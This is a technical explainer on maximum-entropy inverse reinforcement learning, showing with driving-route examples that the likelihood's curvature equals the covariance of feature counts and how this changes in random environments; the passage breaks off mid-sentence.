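# Flat Likelihood Curvature in Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning

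## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its likelihood

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early treatment of the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had already been studying much the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

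*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method that gives every possible course of behaviour a probability that depends on unknown reward weights, then picks the weights that make the observed behaviour most probable. If the probability of the observed behaviour, as a function of the weights, has a sharp peak, only a narrow range of weights fits. But if the peak is nearly flat in some direction, very different weights fit almost equally well, and the method's estimate in that direction means little.

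The motivating case was driving. Ziebart and colleagues had over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and wanted to learn which roads and turns the drivers were trying to avoid. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a later method based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that works on a road graph with 200 million states and improved the accuracy of recommended car routes by 15.9 per cent.

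### A driver with four routes

The setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows when the agent takes an action. For a driver, the states are road segments and the actions are turns. Turning left from a given segment always leads to the same next segment, so this environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the same action can lead to different states, and some of the formulas below need correction. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory, written ζ, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, which here is a complete route. Demonstrations are recorded trajectories.

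Features are known numbers attached to each state, such as the length of a road segment and the minutes it takes to drive. Adding them up along a route gives the route's feature count, f_ζ. The reward of a route is then a weighted sum,

$$\theta \cdot f_\zeta = \theta_1 f_{\zeta,1} + \theta_2 f_{\zeta,2} + \dots,$$

where the reward weights θ are the unknowns. For things a driver dislikes, the weights are negative.

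Suppose a driver has four ways to get to work, and somebody has logged nine of her mornings.

| Route | Kilometres | Minutes | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 21 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Her average trip is 16.7 kilometres long and takes 16.7 minutes. This pair of averages is the demonstrated feature count, f̃.

We can't identify the driver's weights just by looking for ones that make her behaviour optimal, because many different weights do. Suppose she had taken only route A, which is both the shortest and the quickest. A driver who cares only about distance, only about time, or about any mixture of the two would take the same route. Weights of zero also make route A optimal, since every route then scores zero. Ziebart and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason and give the all-zero weights as an example of a degenerate answer.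 More data of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they trace to Russell in 1998.

Her real record is worse because her choices are inconsistent. If A and D are both optimal, they must have equal rewards, so the two weights must be equal in size and opposite in sign. If B is also optimal, both weights must be zero. Only zero weights make all nine trips optimal, and they carry no information about her.

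Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed a way round this in 2004, which was to drop the demand for optimality and look for a policy whose average feature counts match the demonstrated ones. If her true reward is a weighted sum of these features, such a policy earns the same reward as she does, whatever her weights are. But more than one policy can match the averages. Her own route frequencies average 16.7 kilometres and 16.7 minutes, and so do those of a driver who takes A two days in three and D on the third, and never takes B or C. Choosing between them requires another criterion.

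### The maximum-entropy answer

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which satisfies the constraints from the data and assumes as little else as possible. The entropy of a distribution P over routes, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), measures how spread out the distribution is. It is 0.64 for the driver who alternates between A and D and 1.27 for the frequencies in the table. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification from game theory, which is that the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data.

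The form of the answer follows in a few lines. Maximise the entropy subject to two requirements, that the average feature counts equal f̃ and that the probabilities sum to one. Attach a Lagrange multiplier (a price for violating a constraint) to each: θ for the features and μ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \mu = 0,$$

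so log P(ζ) is θ·f_ζ plus a constant that is the same for every route. Exponentiating,

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}).$$

The numerator turns the reward of route ζ into a positive number. The denominator Z(θ), called the partition function, adds up the same expression over every feasible route, so that the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers that enforced the feature constraints have turned into the reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e times, or about 2.7 times, as probable. (Many authors divide the reward by a temperature β, which sets how random the agent is; here β is 1.)

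This is a distribution over trajectories, but it is easy to mistake it for one over reward functions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but then gives the formula above, which has a single vector of weights.

Transport researchers derive the same formula by assuming that a driver maximises utility plus a random shock at every junction. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that, under the usual assumption about the shocks and with deterministic transitions, the product of the probabilities of the successive turns has exactly this exponential form.

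Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning normalises probability over whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes with equal rewards, two of which begin with the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model that spreads probability over the actions at each junction gives one half to the route with its own first road and one quarter to each of the other two, only because of where the roads fork.

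All-zero weights no longer explain every possible set of trips. They predict a quarter of the trips on each route, and the recorded trips are evidence against that prediction. The method gives a unique distribution over trajectories, but some of the original ambiguity can remain because two different weight vectors can produce the same distribution, and maximizing entropy doesn't distinguish between them. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) states that the method leads to a unique solution for the reward parameters, but strictly, this is true only of the distribution.

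### The likelihood and its slope

Fitting the weights means maximising the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. It is easier to work with its logarithm, averaged over the m demonstrations so that the scale does not depend on how many there are:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(\zeta_i \mid \theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

The first term is the average reward of the demonstrated routes. The second is a penalty that grows when the weights assign high reward to routes in general, so weights have a high likelihood only if they favour the demonstrated routes over the alternatives.

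The demonstrations enter this formula only through f̃. If the driver's nine trips had instead been six on A and three on D, L would be the same function, with the same maximum.

The gradient is the vector of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. The first term contributes f̃. For the second, differentiating log Z(θ) gives

$$\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

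which is the feature expectation, the average feature count under the policy that the model predicts at weights θ. So

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

demonstrated counts minus expected counts. At zero weights the model spreads the trips evenly and expects 20 kilometres and 20 minutes. The driver averaged 16.7 of each, so the gradient is −3.3 in both components, and both weights should come down. The climb ends where the two averages agree.

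When the environment is deterministic, L is concave: it has no separate local peaks, so a climb that ends at zero slope has found the maximum. (Ziebart and colleagues call the function "convex", and so do Snoswell and colleagues. They mean that the problem is a convex optimisation problem. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, flip the sign and minimise log Z(θ) minus the average reward, and that function really is convex.)

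With four routes, computing Z takes four exponentials. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, and the number of routes through it grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute Z and the probability of each turn in a backward pass through the network, then use a forward pass to compute the expected number of visits to each segment under the model. These visit counts give the expected features, and hence the gradient, without listing the routes.

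### The curvature at the top

For the nine trips, the best weights are about −0.035 per kilometre and −0.035 per minute (each exactly −(log 2)/20). At these weights, the model gives the four routes probabilities of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, which match the driver's frequencies. This exact match is specific to the example, because two weights can usually reproduce only the average distance and time, not all four frequencies.

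The gradient is zero there, so it has nothing more to offer. What remains is how quickly L drops away on each side, and this is the job of second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix that collects them: its entry in row i and column j records how the slope in weight i changes as weight j changes. At a maximum the second derivatives along any line are negative or zero, so it is convenient to reverse the sign and call minus the Hessian the curvature, C. For a small change δ in the weights away from the best ones θ*,

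$$L(\theta^* + \delta) \approx L(\theta^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top C\, \delta.$$

For the four routes, at the best weights,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 44.9 & 44.0 \\ 44.0 & 44.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvalues of C measure how strongly L curves along each eigenvector. One eigenvector is (1, 1), which raises both weights equally, and its eigenvalue is 88.9. The other is (1, −1), which raises the distance weight and lowers the time weight by the same amount, and its eigenvalue is 0.89. L therefore curves about 100 times as strongly in the first direction as in the second.

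The reason is how kilometres and minutes vary across the routes. Covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own averages, measures how far they rise and fall together. A covariance matrix holds the covariance of every pair of quantities, with each quantity's variance on the diagonal. Across the driver's nine trips, kilometres and minutes each have a variance of 44.9, and their covariance is 44.0. These are the entries of C, because in a deterministic environment the curvature of this likelihood always equals the covariance of feature counts under the learned policy.

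L forms a long, narrow ridge over the plane of weights. Its slope gives the direction of increase, and its curvature measures how sharply the data separate the maximum from nearby points. Adding 0.1 to both weights moves across the ridge and lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.95, which makes the nine trips together about five thousand times less probable. Adding 0.1 to the distance weight and subtracting 0.1 from the time weight moves the same distance along the ridge, but lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.009, which makes the nine trips about 8 per cent less probable. This second step changes the distance weight from −0.035 to +0.065, so nine mornings of data can barely distinguish a driver who dislikes every kilometre from one who enjoys them.

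Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Hessian to measure which directions in weight space demonstrations can identify. Besides finding the best weights, we therefore need to know how much the likelihood falls when the weights move away from them, and in which directions it hardly falls at all.

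## Why the curvature equals the covariance of feature counts

The identity comes from differentiating log Z(θ) twice. The proof uses only the exponential form of the model, so it isn't specific to driving. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the general result that, for every distribution of this form, the gradient of log Z is a mean and its Hessian is a covariance matrix. The proof below holds for deterministic environments but needs a correction for random ones.

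### Two derivatives

The first derivative of log Z is the feature expectation, as the calculation of the slope showed. Writing E[f_i] for the expected count of feature i under the learned policy,

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_{\zeta,i} = E[f_i].$$

The counts f_ζ are fixed numbers, so when we move another weight, θ_j, only the probabilities change. To see how, take the logarithm of a route's probability, log P(ζ|θ) = θ·f_ζ − log Z(θ), and differentiate it:

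$$\frac{\partial \log P(\zeta \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_j} = f_{\zeta,j} - E[f_j].$$

The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so

$$\frac{\partial P(\zeta \mid \theta)}{\partial \theta_j} = P(\zeta \mid \theta)\,\bigl(f_{\zeta,j} - E[f_j]\bigr).$$

Raising the weight on kilometres makes a route more probable if it is longer than the average route, and less probable if it is shorter. The average here is the model's own, at the current weights. Putting this into the first derivative gives

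$$\frac{\partial^2 \log Z}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_{\zeta,i}\,\bigl(f_{\zeta,j} - E[f_j]\bigr) = E[f_i f_j] - E[f_i]\,E[f_j],$$

which is the covariance of the two counts. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its first term is a straight line in the weights, with no second derivative. So the Hessian of L is −Cov(f), and the curvature is C = Cov(f).

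The same calculation works along any direction v in weight space. Moving the weights from θ to θ + tv adds t(v·f_ζ) to the reward of route ζ, so v·f behaves like a single feature with weight t, and

$$v^\top C\, v = \mathrm{Var}(v \cdot f).$$

The curvature therefore depends on how unevenly a change in the weights alters the rewards of the routes. If the change adds two units to every route's reward, it multiplies every numerator and Z by e², so the probabilities stay the same. Because a variance can't be negative, this also proves the earlier claim that L is concave.

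On the driver's commute, if v = (1, −1), then v·f is kilometres minus minutes. This difference is 0, 2, −2 and 0 on routes A to D. At the best weights, its variance is 1.78. Dividing that by 2, the squared length of v, gives 0.89, which is the smaller eigenvalue of C.

### Feature expectations that move together

Because the gradient of log Z is the feature expectation, C is also the derivative of the feature expectation. For a small change δ in the weights,

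$$E_{\theta+\delta}[f] \approx E_\theta[f] + C\,\delta.$$

Column j of C lists how much each expected count rises per unit of weight j. The phrase "collinear feature expectations" can be read as describing these columns, since one policy has only one vector of expected counts. If raising the distance weight and raising the time weight move the expected counts along nearly the same line, then raising one and lowering the other has almost no effect on them. The slope of L then hardly changes either, so the curvature in that direction is near zero.

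*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) also describes the curvature along a direction as the sensitivity of the optimal policy to reward changes in that direction. When the curvature is higher, estimating the reward along that direction takes fewer demonstrations.

### A trip that splits into two choices

The commute's likelihood doesn't separate along its steep and flat directions, so a second example is useful. Suppose the same driver has four ways to get to the station.

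| Route to the station | Kilometres | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Long, by main roads | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Long, by back streets | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Short, by main roads | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Short, by back streets | 0.9 | 1.1 |

At zero weights the model gives each route a probability of one quarter, and the expected trip is 2 kilometres and 2 minutes. The kilometres deviate from their average by 1.1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1.1, and the minutes by 0.9, 1.1, −1.1 and −0.9. The average squared deviation is 1.01 for each, and the average product is 0.99, so

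$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The correlation is 0.98. The eigenvalues are 2 along (1, 1) and 0.02 along (1, −1), and their ratio, the condition number κ, is 100.

Now replace the two weights by their sum and difference, u = θ₁ + θ₂ and w = θ₁ − θ₂. In the order of the table, the rewards of the routes are 3u + 0.1w, 3u − 0.1w, u + 0.1w and u − 0.1w. The partition function factors:

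$$Z = \bigl(e^{3u} + e^{u}\bigr)\bigl(e^{0.1w} + e^{-0.1w}\bigr).$$

So the model's driver makes two independent choices. She picks a long route with a probability that depends only on u, and main roads with a probability that depends only on w:

$$P(\text{long}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2u}}, \qquad P(\text{main}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2w}}.$$

If a fraction p of her recorded trips are long and a fraction q use main roads, the average log-likelihood is

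$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& p \log P(\text{long}) + (1-p)\log P(\text{short}) \\ &+ q \log P(\text{main}) + (1-q)\log P(\text{back}). \end{aligned}$$

The first line involves only u and the second only w, so fitting the reward weights amounts to fitting the biases of two separate coins. L does not depend on how often her long trips are also main-road trips.

The flatness is now easy to see. Choosing long over short changes the reward by 2u, while choosing main roads over back streets changes it by only 0.2w. To make long routes twice as probable as short ones, u has to be 0.35. To make main roads twice as probable as back streets, w has to be 3.5. At zero weights the curvature is 1 in u and 0.01 in w. (These are half the eigenvalues because a step of length one along the diagonal changes u or w by √2.)

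The expected counts change much less when the two weights move in opposite directions than when they move together. Adding 0.1 to both weights lengthens the expected trip by about 200 metres. Adding 0.1 to the distance weight and subtracting 0.1 from the time weight adds 2 metres to the expected trip and reduces its duration by about a tenth of a second.

### Where the demonstrations come in

The demonstrated counts f̃ appear in the slope of L but not in its Hessian. On the commute at zero weights, kilometres and minutes each have a variance of 50.5 and their covariance is 49.5, whichever routes the driver took. If she had taken route A every morning for a year, L would be steeper at that point, but its curvature would be the same.

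Her trips affect the curvature indirectly, by determining where the maximum is. With her nine trips, both weights are −0.035 at the maximum, and the variances there are 44.9 instead of 50.5. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound how fast the curvature can change as the weights change. The third derivative of log Z is a third central moment of the counts, and it can't exceed the variance times the largest distance between a route's counts and the expected counts. For the trip to the station, that distance is always below 2.85, so a weight change of length 0.1 changes the curvature in any direction by at most about a third.

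So a rough guess at the weights is enough to compute the curvature before collecting any demonstrations. Villin and colleagues use this to choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. Because they don't know the expert's true weights at the start, they first cycle through all the available environments, and compare curvatures only once their estimate of the weights is good enough to use.

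Ziebart and colleagues treat each taxi destination as a slightly different decision process and assume that the weights are the same in all of them. Each trip then has its own Z, and the curvature is the average of the trips' covariances. The curvature therefore depends on where the drivers went but not on the routes they took. A trip to the airport is longer than a trip to the corner shop in both kilometres and minutes, but this difference adds nothing to the curvature because the drivers were not choosing between the two destinations.

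Estimating C from the recorded trips can give badly wrong results. The driver with six trips on A and three on D has the same L as the original driver and therefore the same C, with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.89. But the covariance matrix of her own trips has 88.9 in every entry and a smallest eigenvalue of exactly zero, because the kilometres equal the minutes on both of her routes. The likelihood is curved in the direction (1, −1) because the model also gives probability to B and C, but someone who looked only at her records would conclude that it is perfectly flat. Given enough data, the two matrices agree if the driver chooses as the model predicts.

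### Counts along routes and features of roads

C is a covariance over whole trajectories. A table of correlations between the features of individual road segments can be misleading in either direction.

Suppose the network has four segments. One has a toll, one has a speed camera, one has both and one has neither. Across segments the two features are uncorrelated, since a segment with a toll is no more likely to have a camera than one without. If the northern road consists of the first three segments and the southern road of the last one, the northern road has two tolls and two cameras, and the southern road has none. The counts for the two roads are then perfectly collinear, and we could not determine from any number of trips whether a driver who avoids the northern road minds the tolls or the cameras.

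Conversely, features can be correlated across segments while their counts are uncorrelated across routes. Suppose every segment is either motorway or local road, and each feature indicates one of these types. Across segments, their correlation is −1. Suppose also that there are four routes, with one or two motorway segments and one or two local segments in every combination. At zero weights all four routes are equally probable, so the counts are uncorrelated and L curves equally in every direction. This depends on the routes having different numbers of segments. If every route had exactly three, the two counts would always add up to three and would be collinear.

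### The Fisher information

The Fisher information measures how much one observation tells us about unknown parameters, and is defined as the covariance of the gradient of the observation's log-probability. For route ζ, that gradient is f_ζ − E[f], as above. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the Fisher information is Cov(f), the same matrix as C. The curvature of the log-likelihood equals the Fisher information for every data set here because the data don't enter the Hessian, whereas in many models the two are equal only on average over possible data sets. Information from independent demonstrations adds, so the information from m of them is mC, which is the starting point for computing standard errors on the weights.

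Papers scale the matrix differently. When rewards are divided by a temperature β, the Fisher information and the curvature of L are both Cov(f)/β². *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) multiplies the reward by η instead, which gives η²Cov(f). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise a loss that, in deterministic environments, is β times the negative log-likelihood, so their Hessian is Cov(f)/β. All of these matrices are equal at β = 1, and at any temperature they have the same eigenvectors and condition number for given probabilities.

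### Computing the matrix

If the list of routes is short, we can compute each route's probability and then the weighted covariance of the counts. The result depends on which routes are on the list. In their taxi experiments, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good routes instead of the larger set of all routes below some length, which made the computation much faster. A restriction like this can remove curvature. If we delete B and C from the commute, kilometres always equal minutes and the curvature along (1, −1) becomes zero.

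A city has too many routes to enumerate. The forward and backward passes that compute the gradient give the expected number of visits to each segment, but the covariance also depends on how often a route that uses one segment also uses another. The Pittsburgh network has about 90 billion ordered pairs of segments.

The same problem comes up in computational linguistics, where the paths run through a weighted finite-state machine (a graph whose arcs carry weights) and represent sequences of words or symbols. *Higher-order Derivatives of Weighted Finite-state Machines* (2021) studies second-order expectations, which are averages over paths of the product of two additive quantities, and lists the Fisher information matrix as one example. An older method by Li and Eisner stores a matrix on every arc, with one row and one column per feature, so the 22 features in the taxi study would multiply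 the work by 484. The 2021 paper also recovers the pair probabilities by applying automatic differentiation twice, using software that applies the chain rule to the program that computes Z.

For a deterministic decision process there is a way to avoid the pairs altogether. At a junction s, let g(s, a) be the expected feature counts for the rest of the trip if the driver takes turn a. The counts for the rest of the trip vary for two reasons: the turn she takes now, and whatever she does later. The law of total covariance splits the covariance into exactly these parts. Applying it at every junction from the start onwards gives

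$$C = \sum_s D(s)\; \mathrm{Cov}_{a \mid s}\bigl[g(s,a)\bigr],$$

where D(s) is the expected number of visits to s, and the covariance is over the turns available at s, weighted by their probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this formula in which the sum runs over time steps. A backward pass computes g, a forward pass computes D, and what remains is one small covariance matrix per junction. For 22 features and the 900,000 turns in the Pittsburgh network, this last step takes about 230 million multiplications per destination, which is nothing for a modern computer.

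The trip to the station shows how it works. Suppose the driver first decides between long and short, then between main roads and back streets. At zero weights, the expected counts after the first decision are (3, 3) or (1, 1), and after the second they shift by (0.1, −0.1) or (−0.1, 0.1). The two covariance matrices add up to C:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & -0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

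All of the curvature in w comes from the second decision. To find the curvature in one direction v, one can replace the features with the single number v·f and run the same passes.

This works only if the visit counts are correct. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms for the method only approximate them, which the original authors confirmed, and that online implementations mostly use the same approximation. The forward-backward algorithm from Snoswell and colleagues is exact. For each transition, it multiplies the total weight of all partial routes leading up to it, the transition's own weight, and the total weight of all continuations.

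The third option is to sample trajectories from the learned policy and compute the covariance of their feature counts. This is simple and needs no list of states. But n sampled trajectories can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with n or more features the estimate contains flat directions even if the true matrix has none. Sampling can also miss rare trajectories. If 1 per cent of trajectories account for all the variation in some direction, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, which makes the direction look flat.

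When the transition rule is unknown, one can reweight trajectories from another policy. Snoswell and colleagues adapt such a scheme to estimate the gradient and warn that it may favour short trajectories, which receive larger weights. One could use the same weights to estimate the covariance, presumably with the same bias.

Z is harder to compute for robot arms and other systems with continuous states, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid computing it by approximating the distribution over actions with a Gaussian centred near each demonstration. Their likelihood formula contains the Hessian of the reward with respect to the actions, which is easy to confuse with C. That Hessian measures how fast the reward falls if the demonstrator moves slightly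 differently, while C measures how fast the likelihood falls if the weights change slightly.

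## What changes when the environment is random

On the commute, the choice of route fixes the kilometres and the minutes, but most real journeys also depend on chance. The curvature should then depend only on the part of the feature-count covariance that the driver's choices cause. Suppose random delays change the length of every trip by a few minutes, with mean zero and variance 9, whichever route she takes. The variance of kilometres minus minutes rises from 1.78 to 10.78. If the curvature were still the full covariance, L would curve about six times as strongly along (1, −1), and we could estimate her weights much more precisely from the same nine trips. The delays can't justify that extra precision, because she didn't choose them and they aren't evidence of what she wants.

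### Two level crossings

An example with one feature makes the arithmetic easier. The driver has to cross a railway line at either a northern or a southern level crossing. The gates are down 55 per cent of the time at the northern one and 45 per cent at the southern one. The feature is 1 if she has to wait and 0 if she doesn't, and θ is its weight.

At θ = 0 she uses each crossing half the time and waits on half her trips, so the variance of the count is 0.25. Her chance of waiting is 0.45 at one crossing and 0.55 at the other, so her choice accounts for only 0.05², or 0.0025, of that variance. This is the action variance. The other 0.2475 is the dynamics variance, which comes from whether the gates are down when she arrives.

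### A model that lets the driver choose her luck

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues extended their model to random environments by imagining that someone draws the outcome of every possible action in advance. For each draw, the environment is deterministic, so the usual formula applies. The probability of a trajectory is its average probability over all draws.

Even this exact version has the driver choose as if she already knew which gates were down. If the two crossings close independently and she hates waiting, she waits only when both are closed, which happens on about 25 per cent of trips. A real driver, who has to choose without knowing, waits on at least 45 per cent.

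The average over draws is usually intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every draw, which gives the approximation

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The product is the probability of the chance events along the trajectory. It doesn't depend on θ, so the proof for deterministic environments still works, and the Hessian of this log-likelihood is minus the full covariance of feature counts. However, that covariance is for a distribution no driver could produce. For the two crossings, the formula gives waiting a probability of e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which approaches zero as θ becomes more negative.

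Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent. Each trajectory's reward then gains the logarithm of the probability of its chance events, as if the agent could buy a lucky outcome by paying a "log cost". In their example, a shortcut leads with equal probability to a goal worth 1 or to a state worth −100. Its average value is −49.5. The approximation values it at

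$$\log\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-100}\right) \approx 0.31,$$

which is the reward of the good outcome minus log 2. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls values computed this way optimistic and warns that they lead to risk-seeking behaviour.

The estimated weights can be badly wrong as a result. Suppose the driver uses the northern crossing on 10 per cent of her trips, so she waits on 46 per cent of all her trips. A weight of −0.16 makes the approximate distribution match the waiting figure exactly, but it also puts her use of the northern crossing at 49.6 per cent instead of 10. Under the formula, nearly all of the reduction in waiting comes from good luck, so a very slight dislike of waiting is enough to explain it.

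The published algorithm is also inconsistent, because its backward pass computes action probabilities from the approximate distribution while its forward pass counts visits using the true transition probabilities. For the two crossings, the expected share of trips with a wait then stays between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent whatever θ is, so the algorithm can't match 46 per cent. The two passes are consistent in a deterministic environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, for example, still explains the random case using trajectory distributions that include the dynamics.

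### Maximum causal entropy

The remedy is to maximise causal entropy instead of the entropy of whole trajectories. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced causal entropy to this problem. Causal entropy is the sum of the entropies of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. Trajectory entropy also includes the entropy of the transitions so, as Gleave and Toyer point out, maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes.

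Maximising causal entropy while matching the demonstrated feature counts gives a policy that we can compute backwards from the end of the trajectory:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &= \theta \cdot f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \\ V(s) &= \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \\ \pi(a \mid s) &= \exp\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr). \end{aligned}$$

Here f(s, a) holds the features collected at one step, Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The 2008 approximation exponentiates the values of the possible next states before averaging them, so one very good outcome can dominate even if it is very unlikely. Maximum causal entropy averages the values directly, so such an outcome adds little.

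Q is 0.55θ for the north crossing and 0.45θ for the south crossing. The driver chooses north with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1θ)), which is one in ten when θ is about −22. The 2008 approximation gave a θ of −0.16 for the same behaviour.

To fit the weights, let J(θ) be the largest value of expected reward plus causal entropy that any policy can achieve. It takes the place of log Z(θ), and the loss to minimise is

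$$\ell(\theta) = J(\theta) - \theta \cdot \tilde f.$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this approach min-max inverse reinforcement learning, because it minimises over weights a maximum over policies. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of θ plus a constant. A maximum of such functions is convex, so ℓ is convex in every environment. Its gradient is the learned policy's expected feature counts minus f̃, so at the minimum those counts match the demonstrated ones.

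### Action variance and dynamics variance

The Hessian of ℓ is the derivative of the feature expectation, as it was for log Z. To find it, we need to separate the effects of the agent's choices from those of the environment's randomness along a trajectory.

Let g(s, a) again be the expected feature counts for the rest of the trip after the agent takes action a in state s. Let v(s) be the average of g(s, a) over the actions of the learned policy. The feature advantage is the difference,

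$$A(s,a) = g(s,a) - v(s),$$

or how much more of each feature the agent can expect after this action than after its average action in the same state. Chance has a similar term. After the agent acts, the next state may promise higher or lower counts than expected:

$$\delta_t = v(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\, v(s').$$

Adding up both terms along a trajectory gives its total deviation from the feature expectation, because the intermediate expectations cancel:

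$$f_\zeta - E[f] = \sum_t A(s_t,a_t) + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

(If the starting state is random, the second sum includes a term for it.) Suppose the driver goes north at θ = 0 and finds the gates up. Her count is 0 and the expected count was 0.5, so the deviation is −0.5. Choosing north contributed +0.05, since it made a wait more likely, and the open gates contributed −0.55.

No term in these sums is correlated with any other. In any given state, the advantages average to zero over the agent's actions. After any given action, δ averages to zero over the possible next states. Now take two terms from different points in the trajectory. By the time the later one is decided, the earlier one is a known number, and the later one still has an average of zero. The average of their product is therefore zero too. All the cross terms in the covariance vanish, which leaves

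$$\mathrm{Cov}(f) = \underbrace{\sum_t E\bigl[A_t A_t^\top\bigr]}_{\text{action variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_t E\bigl[\delta_t \delta_t^\top\bigr]}_{\text{dynamics variance}}.$$

Only the first part enters the curvature. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Changing the weights changes the action probabilities but not the transitions, and the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to θ is exactly A(s, a). The derivative of the trajectory's log-probability is therefore ΣA_t, and the derivative of the feature expectation is the average of f_ζ times this sum. If we replace f_ζ with E[f] + ΣA_t + Σδ_t, the constant E[f] drops out because the advantages average to zero, and the δ terms drop out because they are uncorrelated with the advantages. What remains is

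$$C = \sum_t E\bigl[A_t A_t^\top\bigr].$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for both discrete and continuous states and actions, and show that at temperature 1 it is also the Fisher information of a trajectory. In a deterministic environment every δ is zero and C = Cov(f), as before.

The junction formula for C, which adds up the covariance of g over the available turns, still holds in a random environment if g averages over the possible next states, and it gives the action variance. Sampling trajectories and taking the covariance of their counts no longer works, because that covariance also includes the dynamics variance. On the commute with random delays, this method would give a curvature of 5.4 along (1, −1) instead of 0.89, and for the two crossings its result would be 100 times too large. Because the dynamics variance is never negative, the covariance of sampled counts can overstate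 the curvature but never understate it, so it can make a flat direction look well determined. From here on, C means the action variance when the environment is random.

### The likelihood of the actions

A third objective is the likelihood of the driver's actions given the states she was in, which is the sum of log π(a_t|s_t) over her trips. This is the ordinary likelihood of the demonstrations, since the transition probabilities only add a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. In a deterministic environment, its negative average is the min-max loss. In a random one there is an extra term:

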